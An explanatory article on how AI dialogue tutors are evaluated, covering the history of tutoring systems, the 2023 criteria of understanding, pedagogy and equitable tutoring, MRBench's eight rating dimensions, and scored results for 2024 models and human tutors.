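# How AI dialogue tutors are judged on understanding, pedagogy and equitable tutoring

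## What a dialogue tutor does and what there is to judge

A dialogue tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time through conversation, usually typed, as the student works on a problem or asks about a topic. Most dialogue tutors today run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Judging such a tutor means asking whether it teaches, which is a separate question from whether its statements are true. A reply can be accurate and friendly and still leave the student unable to do the next problem alone.

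AI dialogue tutors are modelled on the private human tutor, who looks for the confusion in one student's thinking and helps to clear it up. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) cites research in which students with their own tutor did much better than students who only had lectures. This kind of teaching works only with very small groups, so there have never been enough tutors, and researchers have tried for decades to build a program that could do the job.

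### From hand-written rules to language models

SCHOLAR, an early dialogue tutor from 1970, questioned students in ordinary language and accepted typed answers. Its best-documented successor is AutoTutor, begun in 1997. *AutoTutor and Family* (Nye, Graesser and Hu, 2014) describes how AutoTutor compared a student's words with stored sets of correct answers and common wrong ones. Depending on the match, it chose a ready-made type of turn, such as a request to say more, a hint or, when hints had failed, a statement of the right answer.

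Systems of this kind could teach, but people had to write them subject by subject. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) notes that AutoTutor's approach required model answers from experts, hand-set thresholds for how close a match had to be, and a separate representation of the knowledge for each task. Wrong answers were the hardest part to prepare because, as Nye and colleagues note, the range of possible misunderstandings is vast and even experts have trouble anticipating them.

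Language models removed most of that labour. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), observes that a single prompt (a set of written instructions to the model) is now enough to produce a fluent tutor, and that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. Developers can instead fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In a Google report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) chose fine-tuning after finding most good teaching too subtle to put into a prompt. They were judging the models of 2024, and noted that each new model was easier to steer by prompt. With either method, the model produces the tutor's turns during the conversation, so nobody can check them in advance.

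### The task

*Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) sets out the task formally. Up to three things go into the model:

- the conversation history *H*, meaning every turn so far by tutor and student;
- teaching material *K*, if there is any, such as a grammar rule or a textbook passage;
- a teacher move *a*, if someone has chosen one, which is a label for what the next turn should do (give a hint, ask a question, correct an error).

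The model outputs one tutor reply *y*, the next turn in the conversation. It searches for the reply with the highest probability, written *p*(*y* | *a*, *H*, *K*) in the paper, and generates it word by word, with each word depending on the previous words and the same three inputs. In one Italian lesson from the paper, the material includes the rule that colour words follow the noun. The student has put the colour first, the move is "correction", and the human tutor reminds the student of the rule.

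A model's task is much easier when its input includes the teaching move. If it receives the label "hint", it only has to phrase a hint. Without the label, it also has to decide whether this student needs a hint now, and much of the skill of teaching lies in that decision. The 2023 paper tested both arrangements. A tutor that runs on a prompt alone normally has to make the decision itself.

Lists of teacher moves vary between datasets. *MATHDIAL* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), a collection of almost 3,000 tutoring dialogues about maths word problems, uses four. *Focus* directs the student to the next step ("So what should you do next?"), and *probing* asks for reasons or changes the problem to bring out the idea behind it ("Why do you think you need to add these numbers?"). *Telling* reveals the method or the answer. Greetings and other small talk count as *generic*.

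Focus and probing are both forms of scaffolding, which is temporary help that lets a student do what they could not yet do alone. Telling can also help, since a student who stays stuck may give up. The teachers who wrote the tutor's side of MathDial told the student more as a conversation went on. They reported clearing up the student's confusion in almost 89% of the dialogues, about 75% mainly through scaffolding questions and 14% by revealing most of the answer. A language model played the student, so these figures describe how experienced teachers choose to proceed but don't measure what a child would have learned.

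Much of the research on evaluation concentrates on how the tutor replies when a student has just made a mistake or shown confusion. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) calls this task mistake remediation. The tutor is given the conversation up to that point and must write the next reply. The mistake may come from a misconception, which is a wrong idea that will produce the same error again, or only from a slip in calculation. The tutor should treat the two differently, because a misconception usually needs a conversation, while a calculator can correct a slip. The MathDial teachers classed around 80% of the errors in their dialogues as conceptual, but a language model had produced these errors and the researchers had selected them for being frequent.

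In a dataset of recorded dialogues, the reference reply is the turn the human tutor wrote at a given point. Developers train models to imitate reference replies and also score new replies by their similarity to them. Many papers call the reference reply the "ground truth", which overstates its status. Jurenka and colleagues point out that there is no single best reply, because many replies to the same student turn may be equally valuable for teaching.

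### The request and the interest

A question-answering system succeeds once the user has the right answer, but a student who asks for the answer to tonight's homework may need to be able to work out such answers without help in an exam. Developers train general-purpose models to be "helpful", and Jurenka and colleagues argue that helpfulness in this sense is often at odds with learning, because students get the answers without the practice and may mistake that ease for mastery.

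A model that solves problems well can still tutor poorly. When Macina and colleagues asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to act as a tutor, it revealed the solution 66% of the time and gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. A year later, Maurya and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 answered questions well but were often less competent as tutors.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of students using an ordinary assistant in a university course on artificial intelligence in 2024 and 2025. The model, GPT-4o-mini, had no instruction beyond being a helpful assistant. Of its 14,637 replies to 203 students, 55.2% gave a complete solution and 40.3% explained an approach that the student still had to apply. Only 0.3% gave a hint, and 2.0% asked the student to reason or try. A language model classified the replies and agreed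 with human labels about three times in four. Its most common error was to label a full solution as an explanation, so the true share of full solutions is probably higher than 55.2%.

That was one course and a small model that is now old, but newer models have shown a similar tendency. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a simulated student's reasoning through brain teasers, which they could interrupt. The models interrupted more often and much earlier than human participants did, and 14.2% of their messages revealed the full solution, compared with 5.4% of the human ones. The human participants came from an online panel and were not selected as teachers, so the study compares the models with ordinary people.

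Students mostly say that they do not want to be given the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary students in China what a tutor should do when they are stuck on a maths problem, and 65.6% chose hints that let them keep thinking, while 3.0% chose the correct answer. Students may act differently late in the evening from how they answer a questionnaire. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), which draws on interviews about homework and exam preparation in China, found that students accepted deep learning as a goal but "wanted to decide when deep learning was worth the time".

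Withholding an answer is therefore not always good teaching. Educational researchers call the problem of how much to help the assistance dilemma, because too little help leaves the student stuck and too much lets the student skip the effort that produces learning. Jurenka and colleagues ran into the problem of too little help when users complained that early versions of Google's tutor asked unnecessary questions, which slowed them down and frustrated them. The developers then steered later versions to hold back less.

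### A worked example

The following problem and replies are made for illustration. Three boxes hold 12 pencils each, and 7 pencils are given away. How many are left? A student writes 3 + 12 = 15 and then 15 − 7 = 8. The right answer is 29, since 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29. Here are four possible tutor replies:

- "Correct, well done"
- "The answer is 29"
- "Good try!"
- "Not quite. How many pencils are in one box, and how many boxes are there?"

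Both lines of the student's arithmetic are correct, but the student has added a number of boxes to a number of pencils. Two lines of working are not enough to tell whether the student has a misconception, such as believing that two numbers in a story always call for addition, or just missed the word "each".

If a tutor replies "Correct, well done" to a student who used a wrong method, the reply is false. The student will keep using that method, now with the tutor's approval, and the warm tone makes the approval more convincing.

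The reply "The answer is 29" is at least true, and the student can infer from it that 8 was wrong. But it doesn't explain where the 29 comes from or what was wrong with adding. A student could copy the number down and be no better prepared for the next problem. Giving the answer with an explanation might be sensible after several failed hints, but giving the answer as the first response to a first error ends the problem before the student can try again.

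"Good try!" contains no error and doesn't reveal the answer, but it doesn't help the student. The student doesn't learn whether 8 is right, might well think the praise means it is, and has nothing to do next.

The last reply is the best of the four. It indicates that something is wrong, points to the two quantities the student combined incorrectly, and leaves the student to work out that they should be multiplied. But both numbers are already in the problem, so the student could answer "12 and 3" and add them again. The tutor also doesn't ask why the student added, which a tutor would need to know to distinguish a misconception from careless reading. "What does your 15 count?" would be about as good, yet the two replies share almost no words. If one were the reference reply, a comparison of wording would give the other a low score.

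### One reply, a whole conversation, and what the student has learned

An evaluator can examine a tutor at three levels. The simplest is the single reply, as in the pencil example, where a rater reads the conversation so far and judges the tutor's next turn. Most evaluations use this level, largely for practical reasons. Jurenka and colleagues note that single turns are easier to collect, less tiring to rate, and can be rated by people with less expertise. But they consider the validity of these judgments low, because tutoring inherently takes many turns.

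An evaluator who reads the whole conversation can see what happens when the student does answer "12 and 3, so 15". The tutor might repeat its question, suggest drawing the boxes, or give up and tell the student the answer. Each of these could look reasonable once but be wrong the fifth time. Some faults can't be judged from a single turn at all. For example, one of the statements that Google's raters had to assess was that the tutor "does not contradict earlier parts of the conversation". Rating whole conversations requires expert raters and more concentration. It also requires somebody to supply the student's side, using a real learner, a paid role-player or a simulated student, which is a language model told to act as one.

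The third level is what the student can do afterwards. Suppose that a week later, without a tutor, the student gets a problem about four bags of 6 marbles each, from which 5 marbles go missing. A student who received "The answer is 29" has a correct worksheet but may still write 4 + 6, and one who worked through the question about boxes may or may not write 4 × 6. Even a careful rating of the earlier conversation only predicts how the student will do on this new problem, and checking that prediction requires testing the student.

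Such tests are rare. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. In 76, the evidence supported a claim about at least the quality of the teaching, and in 27 it also supported a claim about some effect on the task or the interaction. Ten measured learning in human students, and one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Some of the studies set out only to build a component, such as a simulated student or an automatic scorer, so these counts are not a failure rate. But even among the 62 studies whose tutors followed an explicit teaching strategy, where a claim to teach would be more expected, only ten measured human learning.

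## Understanding, pedagogy and equitable tutoring in the 2023 study

Tests of learning are rare, so most research relies on people's judgments of what the tutor writes. Jakub Macina and six colleagues set out early criteria for these judgments in *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring*, presented at a European computational linguistics conference in May 2023. They examined whether a tutor understands the student, teaches well and practises "equitable tutoring", by which they meant giving the student a chance to reflect, explain, try or take up a further challenge.

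The 2023 study judged understanding, pedagogy and equitable tutoring in two separate human evaluations. In the first, annotators rated single replies on four criteria, one of which was equitable tutoring. In the second, expert Italian speakers typed the student's side of a conversation with a model and sorted its errors into Understanding and Pedagogy. Nobody scored the same set of replies for all three, so percentages from the second evaluation can't be compared directly with ratings from the first.

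### The models and the exercise

Both studies used CIMA, a set of short Italian exercises. Stasaski, Kao and Hearst (2020), in *CIMA*, had crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) play both tutor and student. The student looks at a picture and translates a phrase such as "is in front of the blue tree". The dataset has only five labels for the tutor's moves: hint, open-ended question, correction, confirmation and other.

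The researchers also trained models on a harder dataset, the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus, which contains online English lessons given by real teachers and has 23 labels for moves. When a model had to choose the next move itself, it matched the human tutor's choice 71.2% of the time on the Italian exercises and 21.8% of the time on the English lessons. Even on the Italian exercises, it favoured the most common moves and asked fewer follow-up questions than the human tutors did. The two human studies covered only the easier Italian exercises.

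The models were tiny by today's standards. Most were versions of BART, an early language model that learned by restoring damaged text. Its smaller version, BART-base, has 139 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), according to Macina and colleagues' later work on MathDial. The open model Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many, though only 41 billion are active at once, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). BART-base also had only 2,715 examples from which to learn how an Italian tutor replies.

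The error rates from 2023 therefore don't show how often current tutors make mistakes. A December 2025 paper is titled *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*. The 2023 study's criteria and its ratings of human tutors' replies are more useful today than its error rates, because they don't depend on the size of the model.

### Rating single replies

The first study compared four models:

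- a retrieval model, which writes nothing new and picks the best-matching reply from the training data;
- BART-base, which receives the human tutor's move (for example "correction") and writes a reply to fit it;
- a variant of BART-base with extra signals that push it to stay close to the vocabulary and grammar rules of the exercise;
- a "joint" version of BART-base, which first chooses a move and then writes the reply.

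Of these, the joint model is the closest to a working tutor, because in a real lesson no human tutor supplies the move.

Four annotators, one of whom had advanced Italian, rated replies on a three-point scale from "disagree" to "completely agree". Each labelled 60 examples, including 20 that all four labelled. (The paper's wording, "All annotators labeled 60 examples in total", could also mean 60 between them.) The annotators also rated 20 reference replies, which the crowdworkers had written in the tutor's role.

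| Criterion | Statement to agree or disagree with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The reply is grammatical and fluent. | Very high for all four models |
| Coherence | The reply follows naturally from the conversation and does not conflict with it or with the label for the tutor's move. | Good for the three models that write their own replies, poor for the retrieval model |
| Correctness | The reply is factually correct and respects the concepts of the lesson. | All four models comparable to the reference replies |
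| Equitable tutoring | The reply gives the student an opportunity to learn, through space for reflection or explanation, a follow-up challenge or another form of engagement. | Clear deficiencies in the models and in the reference replies |

Fluency did little to separate good tutors from bad ones, since even a model of this size wrote fluent sentences. Correctness did not separate the models either. The retrieval model copied sentences from human tutors, so most of what it wrote was true, but its replies often had little to do with what the student had just said. The researchers note that a reply can be correct and still not fit the conversation. For example, "Viola is the word for purple" is a true statement about Italian even when the student has asked about trees or already given the right answer.

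None of the scheme's four statements directly covers whether the tutor judged the student's answer correctly, though this is the most important thing for a tutor to get right. If the tutor misjudges the answer, an annotator could mark the reply down under correctness, because it is false, or under coherence, because it conflicts with what the student wrote.

The paper describes only one of the four annotators as having advanced Italian, and none as a teacher. The other three presumably had to rely on each exercise's word list and grammar rules to judge correctness. Judging equitable tutoring requires less Italian, but teaching experience would have helped the annotators judge what helps a student learn.

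### The low scores of the human tutors

The ratings of the reference replies matter most for later research. A model that perfectly imitated CIMA's reference replies would leave students little room to think. The researchers suggested that this could explain their own models' weakness, and advised that future datasets rely more on experts and less on crowdworkers.

The sample of 20 replies leaves the size of the problem uncertain. The researchers present the averages in a chart and note that ratings for coherence and equitable tutoring varied widely. In the worst case, with half of the replies rated 1 and half rated 3, the 95% margin around the average would be nearly half a point in either direction on the 1-to-3 scale. The researchers report no figure for agreement between annotators, so the wide variation could mean that some human replies were good and others poor, or that the annotators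 understood "learning opportunity" differently.

Sensible tutors are also likely to receive low scores. If a student asks whether "viola" means purple, "That is correct" is a good answer. An annotator who applies the statement literally still has to rate it low, because it offers no space for reflection and no further challenge. A conversation could contain several such replies and still give the student plenty to do, but an annotator who rates one reply at a time would not credit the tutor for that.

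For the later MathDial ratings, Macina and colleagues used the equitable tutoring criterion again, this time describing it as room to explore the problem and its possible solutions. Three expert annotators each rated 50 replies. Teachers' replies averaged 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for a fine-tuned model with 780 million parameters and 1.43 for the ChatGPT of the time. Human tutors can therefore score fairly well on this criterion even when annotators see one reply at a time, so the method alone does not explain the low scores in CIMA.

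This doesn't show that the teachers' training made the difference. The annotators agreed only modestly on this criterion (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and the subject had changed from Italian vocabulary to maths word problems. Good questions can help a student work out the next step of a calculation, but not the Italian for "purple". The 2023 researchers also mention an earlier evaluation that found similar weaknesses in the English chatroom lessons, where the tutors were real teachers. Crowdwork may well produce poor teaching, but these 20 ratings alone can't establish that it was the cause.

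### Counting errors in reworded conversations

For the second study the researchers wanted something closer to real use, in which students write things that are not in the dataset. They took conversations at random from the CIMA test set and asked two expert speakers of Italian to reword them in a chat window. The joint version of BART-base supplied the tutor's replies. The two experts then assigned its faults to categories that the researchers had defined beforehand:

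- Understanding covers the ability to reason about the student's solutions, the misconceptions behind them and the concepts of the lesson.
- Pedagogy is "being able to use effective pedagogy to instruct students".

Of the 20 reworded conversations, 45% contained Understanding errors and 10% contained Pedagogical errors. The experts labelled 50% of the conversations good.

Four of the ten examples printed in the paper carry an error label. In the clearest case, the student writes "di fronte all'albero blu", the correct translation of "in front of the blue tree". The tutor replies "Almost, tree is all'albero" and asks the student to try again. The experts labelled this an incorrect assessment of the solution, under Understanding. The student had already written "all'albero", so the correction gives them nothing to change, and a student who trusts the tutor may abandon a correct answer.

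In another version the student misplaces the colour and writes "di fronte blu all'albero". The tutor correctly replies that "blu" should come after "all'albero", but adds that this will "make the word 'tree'", when it would make "blue tree". The label for this error is "incorrect translation", again under Understanding. A student could follow the advice and produce the right phrase, but come away with a false idea of what one of its words means.

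The third error comes from a different exercise, involving something purple. The student offers "vicino all'albero" ("next to the tree") and asks whether a sentence can start with the preposition. The tutor answers that the preposition for "purple" is "viola". Purple is not a preposition, and the tutor doesn't answer the student's question about word order. The experts called this a meaning mismatch, which also counts as an Understanding error.

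In the only printed example of a Pedagogical error, the student mistakenly writes "dietro" ("behind") where the phrase needs "di fronte". The tutor replies with the complete correct phrase. The reply is accurate, but it leaves the student nothing to do and doesn't show which word was wrong. The tutor could have said that "dietro" means "behind" and asked the student to look at the picture again.

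This last example also shows how one kind of error can hide another. The tutor gives the whole answer without commenting on the student's version, so nobody can tell whether it had identified the wrong word. A tutor that always revealed the answer would make very few visible Understanding errors.

The six examples without an error label show what the experts accepted. One student has forgotten the colour and asks for a hint, and the tutor replies "Purple is viola", which gives the answer instead of a hint. Perhaps the experts accepted this because the student still had to build the rest of the phrase, or because it is hard to hint at a single word. Another student writes "al albero" where Italian needs "all'albero", and the tutor objects that "tree is all'albero not albero". But "albero" does mean tree, and the student's mistake was in "al". A stricter annotator could have labelled the tutor's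 reply an Understanding error.

Four of the five replies in the blue-tree exercise begin with "Almost", including the reply to the correct answer. The model may have learned that tutors tend to say "Almost" after an attempt, whether or not the attempt is correct. If so, some of its seemingly accurate assessments of wrong answers were partly luck, and it would appear more accurate the more often students were wrong.

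The two studies' results seem to conflict. The models scored as high as the human tutors on correctness, yet nearly half of the reworded conversations contained an Understanding error. This is partly because the first study used student lines from the dataset, while the second used new wording and new mistakes. The correctness criterion probably explains some of the remaining difference, since a reply can meet it by being true in isolation.

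Equitable tutoring was weak in the first study, while Pedagogical errors were uncommon in the second. This difference is mostly due to what the annotators were looking for. A reply counts as a Pedagogical error only if it does something wrong, such as revealing the solution, but it has to do something useful to score well on equitable tutoring. "That is correct" does neither, so it gets a low rating for equitable tutoring without counting as an error.

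### How much weight the percentages can bear

The three percentages add up to 105%. In a sample of 20, they correspond to 9, 2 and 10 conversations, for a total of 21. If "good" means free of errors, the simplest explanation is that one conversation contained both an Understanding error and a Pedagogical one. This is plausible because the categories don't exclude each other, and a tutor can misjudge an answer and then give the solution away.

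But the 45% and 10% may not be comparable. The researchers give the first as a share of conversations and the second as a share of "responses", and they don't report how many responses there were. If each conversation contained one reply from the model, as the printed examples do, the two totals would be the same. If some conversations had several replies, 10% of replies could mean Pedagogical errors in more than two conversations.

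Even on the simplest reading, 20 conversations give a very rough estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested ways of calculating error bars for small evaluations of language models. They found that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and so needs large samples, usually understates the uncertainty in small ones. It can also produce impossible values, such as the 95% interval of −3% to 23% it gives for 2 errors in 20 conversations.

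One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of conversations and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the 9 conversations out of 20 with an Understanding error, this gives a range of roughly 26% to 66%, so the true rate in such conversations could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds. For 2 out of 20 the range is roughly 3% to 30%, and for the 10 out of 20 that were good it is 30% to 70%. The abstract of the 2023 paper mentions errors "in 45% of conversations" without giving a range.

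There is somewhat better, but still thin, evidence that Understanding errors were more common than Pedagogical ones. If one conversation had both kinds, then eight had only an Understanding error and one had only a Pedagogical error. If the two kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

These calculations treat the 20 conversations as independent, which they probably are not. All ten printed examples are rewordings of two source dialogues, five from each. A model that handles the blue-tree exercise badly is likely to do so in several versions of it, so ten such conversations provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If the experts made the other ten in the same way, the study uses only about four exercises. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard intervals were unreliable for small samples of grouped items, even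 with the usual correction for grouping. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the Wilson ranges suggest.

The student answers also came from experts rather than learners. In the blue-tree exercise, the experts systematically tried a correct answer, then ones with a misplaced adjective, a wrong article, a wrong noun and a wrong preposition. This is a good way to find where a model fails, but the resulting error rate depends on which mistakes the experts chose. The researchers acknowledge that the study needed more participants and planned a larger one with real language learners.

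The study does establish that these kinds of error occur. One clear case of a tutor rejecting a right answer is enough to show that evaluators need a category for it, however wide the confidence intervals are, so the examples have more lasting value than the percentages.

### Where the two error categories came from

The researchers adapted Understanding and Pedagogy from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report on large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In its education section, Ali Malik, Dorottya Demszky and others discuss what such a model would need to help students.

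According to that section, giving useful feedback requires understanding the subject matter and "noticing", a term from education research for working out why a student made a mistake. In the section's example, a student adds 26 and 19 and gets 315 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, adding 2 and 1 to get 3, and writing the results side by side. A calculator can show that 315 is wrong, but a tutor who notices can see that the student doesn't know how to carry. The section describes existing models as already helpful with subject matter, and noticing as much less explored.

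Teaching also requires a third ability, which the section calls understanding pedagogy. It includes asking Socratic questions, offering analogies and contrasting cases, using encouraging language, adjusting the difficulty and choosing examples that suit the student's interests. This ability builds on the other two, since it is hard to choose a good question without some idea of what the student is thinking.

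Malik and colleagues described abilities that a future system would need. The 2023 researchers turned this description into a way of sorting faults and lost part of it. They combined subject matter and noticing into one category, although a tutor could be strong in one and weak in the other. The printed Understanding errors are a right answer that the tutor rejected, a wrong meaning for a word and a muddled reply to a question. None of them is a failure to notice in the sense of the 315 example. The description also listed many teaching techniques, but the only pedagogy fault in the printed examples is revealing the answer.

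Blodgett and Madaio (2021), in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, objected that the Stanford section used "understanding" for at least three things: what students understand of a subject, what models "understand" of it, and what models "understand" of teaching and student behaviour. In their view models match patterns and do not understand, and the shared word could lead teachers to trust them more than they should. Their objection is useful for evaluation even if one disagrees with them about models. An annotator who records an Understanding error can see the fault in a reply but not its cause. The reply to the correct blue-tree answer would look the same whether the model had compared the answer with the solution incorrectly or had simply produced its habitual "Almost".

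Another evaluation scheme, the 2022 AI Teacher Test by Anaïs Tack and Chris Piech, assesses whether a reply sounds like a teacher, shows understanding of the student and helps the student. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (2023) notes that this test also followed the Stanford report's recommendations, and Piech was one of the education section's authors. The overlap between the two schemes is therefore weak evidence that researchers arrived at the same criteria independently.

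MathDial kept three of the four rating criteria and dropped fluency. When Maurya and colleagues compared existing schemes in 2024, they judged this one incomplete and matched its parts to their own list of eight criteria. They matched correctness to "mistake identification", which fills the gap in the original wording by asking whether the tutor has recognised the student's mistake. They matched equitable tutoring to "revealing of the answer", which is easier to judge but much narrower. The empty praise in the pencil example, "Good try!", would pass because it doesn't reveal the answer.

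## How error categories and rating scales are defined

Annotators can't reliably apply an instruction such as "judge whether this tutor teaches well", because one will look for hints and another for kindness. Researchers therefore replace it with questions about the text of the tutor's reply. For each question, they fix the possible answers, define what each one covers, and decide which one a good tutor should receive.

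Maurya and colleagues followed these steps for MRBench, the set of rated tutor replies they released in 2024. They started from four principles of good teaching, one of which was to encourage active learning. That principle is too broad to label, so they applied it to a single situation, the tutor's reply to a student's mistake in maths. They reasoned that a tutor encourages active learning in that situation by guiding the student instead of revealing the answer immediately. An annotator can check part of this by reading the reply, so one of their questions was "Does the tutor reveal the final answer (whether correct or not)?"

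The other three principles were adapting to the student, managing how much the student has to take in at once, and motivating them. From the four principles, the researchers developed eight questions, which they call dimensions. They also considered grammar and empathy but left them out. In a pilot on eight dialogues, none of the four annotators found a dimension missing or redundant.

### The middle answer

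For six of the eight dimensions, the answers are "yes", "to some extent" and "no". Clear cases are easy to rate, so the definitions matter most for "to some extent". For locating a mistake, *GRADE* (2026), a paper on automatic evaluation of tutors, uses "yes" when the tutor locates the mistake clearly and correctly, "to some extent" when the location is partial or vague, and "no" when the tutor gives no location.

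Examples make such wording easier to apply. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) adapts the eight dimensions to a voice tutor for children learning Scratch, a programming language of visual blocks. For whether the tutor locates the mistake, its example of "yes" is a reply that names the faulty block, and its example of "to some extent" is a reply that only directs the child to the "Motion" category of blocks.

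A poorly defined middle label can hide serious faults. In MRBench, "to some extent" for guidance covers help that is incomplete, partly wrong or completely wrong, while "no" means the tutor gave no guidance. A completely wrong hint therefore gets a better label than no guidance. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) converts the labels into numbers, with 1 point for "yes", 0.5 for "to some extent" and 0 for "no", so a completely wrong hint would earn half a point.

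Petukhova and Kochmar co-authored the original MRBench scheme, but their 2026 paper, *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, describes this boundary differently. It says that "no" could mean either missing or factually incorrect guidance. Jacobs and colleagues avoided the problem by giving incorrect guidance its own label. In their classroom study, 19.7% of the tutor's turns contained a wrong instruction and 18.8% gave guidance that was incomplete, redundant or otherwise weak. These two groups would be hard to tell apart with MRBench's labels.

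### Four schemes compared

Maurya and colleagues drew on four earlier schemes: Tack and Piech's 2022 test, the 2023 criteria and two schemes from 2024. In one of the 2024 schemes, Nico Daheim and colleagues rated whether replies were targeted, correct and actionable. In the other, Rose Wang and colleagues rated replies for usefulness, care and human-likeness, which correspond to guidance, tone and human-likeness in MRBench. The table shows how Maurya and colleagues matched the remaining three schemes to their own.

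| Dimension in MRBench | Question | Desired answer | Tack and Piech | 2023 criteria | Daheim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognised a mistake in the student's response? | Yes | Understands the student | Correctness | Correct |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point accurately to a genuine mistake and its location? | Yes | – | – | Targeted |
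| Revealing of the answer | Does the tutor reveal the final answer, right or wrong? | No | – | Equitable tutoring | – |
| Providing guidance | Does the tutor offer correct and relevant help, such as an explanation, hint or example? | Yes | Helps the student | – | – |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | – | – | Actionable |
| Coherence | Is the reply logically consistent with the student's previous responses? | Yes | – | Coherence | – |
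| Tutor tone | Is the reply encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Speaks like a teacher | – | – |
| Human-likeness | Does the reply sound natural rather than robotic? | Yes | Speaks like a teacher | – | – |

Two dimensions have their own sets of options. For tone, the annotator chooses one of the three descriptions in the question. For revealing the answer, the options are "no", "yes" with a correct answer and "yes" with an incorrect one.

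Maurya and colleagues say Tack and Piech's test covers both tone and human-likeness but don't name the relevant ability, so the table matches both to "speaks like a teacher" by elimination.

Maurya and colleagues considered Tack and Piech's categories too abstract and thought Daheim's combined several qualities in one criterion. A short list is quicker to apply, but it makes a low score harder to explain. If a rater decides a tutor did not "help the student", a developer can't tell whether the hint was wrong, missing or impossible to act on.

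### Scoring the four pencil replies

In the pencil problem, the student adds 3 boxes and 12 pencils instead of multiplying, and answers 8 instead of 29. These labels are one reasonable application of MRBench's definitions to the four replies:

| Dimension | "Correct, well done" | "The answer is 29" | "Good try!" | "Not quite. How many pencils are in one box, and how many boxes are there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
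| Mistake identification | No | To some extent | No | Yes |
| Mistake location | No | No | No | To some extent |
| Revealing of the answer | No | Yes (correct) | No | No |
| Providing guidance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Actionability | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Encouraging | Neutral | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Human-likeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

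For *mistake identification*, a tutor who replies "Not quite" tells the student that something is wrong. The reply "The answer is 29" only implies it, so "to some extent" is a fair label. "Good try!" could follow a right or wrong answer, and Petukhova and Kochmar give the similar phrase "Nice try" as an example of a reply that fails to identify a mistake.

For *mistake location*, the question about boxes counts as partial because it directs the student to the two numbers they combined incorrectly but doesn't mention the addition. None of the other replies refers to the student's working.

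Under *revealing of the answer*, only "The answer is 29" counts as revealing it. "Correct, well done" is an awkward case because it confirms a wrong final answer the student has already given. On a literal reading, this reply reveals nothing, so it receives the desired label.

The question about boxes offers guidance because it is a relevant hint, and it is actionable because it gives the student something to do. A strict annotator might call the hint incomplete, since the student could still add the two numbers. The other three replies contain neither a hint nor a next step.

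*Coherence.* All four replies respond to what the student wrote. The label for "Correct, well done" is the most doubtful in the table, because the reply is consistent with the student's response but not with the problem. An annotator who took the problem into account would answer "no".

*Tone and human-likeness.* The two replies that praise the student are encouraging, and the other two are neutral. A person could have written any of them.

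None of the eight dimensions separately rates whether what the tutor says is true. The definition of guidance includes correctness, but a tutor that offers no guidance can't be rated lower on that dimension for being wrong. In response to a wrong answer, "Correct, well done" and "Good try!" therefore receive identical labels on all eight dimensions, although the first is false and the second is only empty.

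### How the tutors of 2024 scored

MRBench contains 192 conversations that end with a student's mistake or confusion. Of these, 132 come from MathDial, in which a language model played the student, and 60 from Bridge, a dataset of real tutoring sessions with elementary school students. Maurya and colleagues had seven language models write the next reply and added the replies of human tutors. People labelled all 1,596 replies. The table gives the percentage of each tutor's replies that received the desired label, rounded to whole numbers.

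| Tutor | Mistake identified | Mistake located | Answer withheld | Guidance | Actionable | Coherent | Encouraging | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice humans (60 replies) | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 50 | 90 | 35 |
| Expert humans | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 79 | 12 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 90 | 38 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 92 | 16 | 91 |
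| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 86 | 64 | 70 | 87 | 15 | 95 |
| Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 89 | 55 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 55 | 74 | 45 | 43 | 81 | 20 | 94 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 | 57 | 22 | 68 |
| Phi3 | 29 | 26 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 45 | 52 |

(The paper's main table gives the expert humans 92% for an encouraging tone. This is probably a misprint, because the paper's separate figures for the two datasets work out to 12%.)

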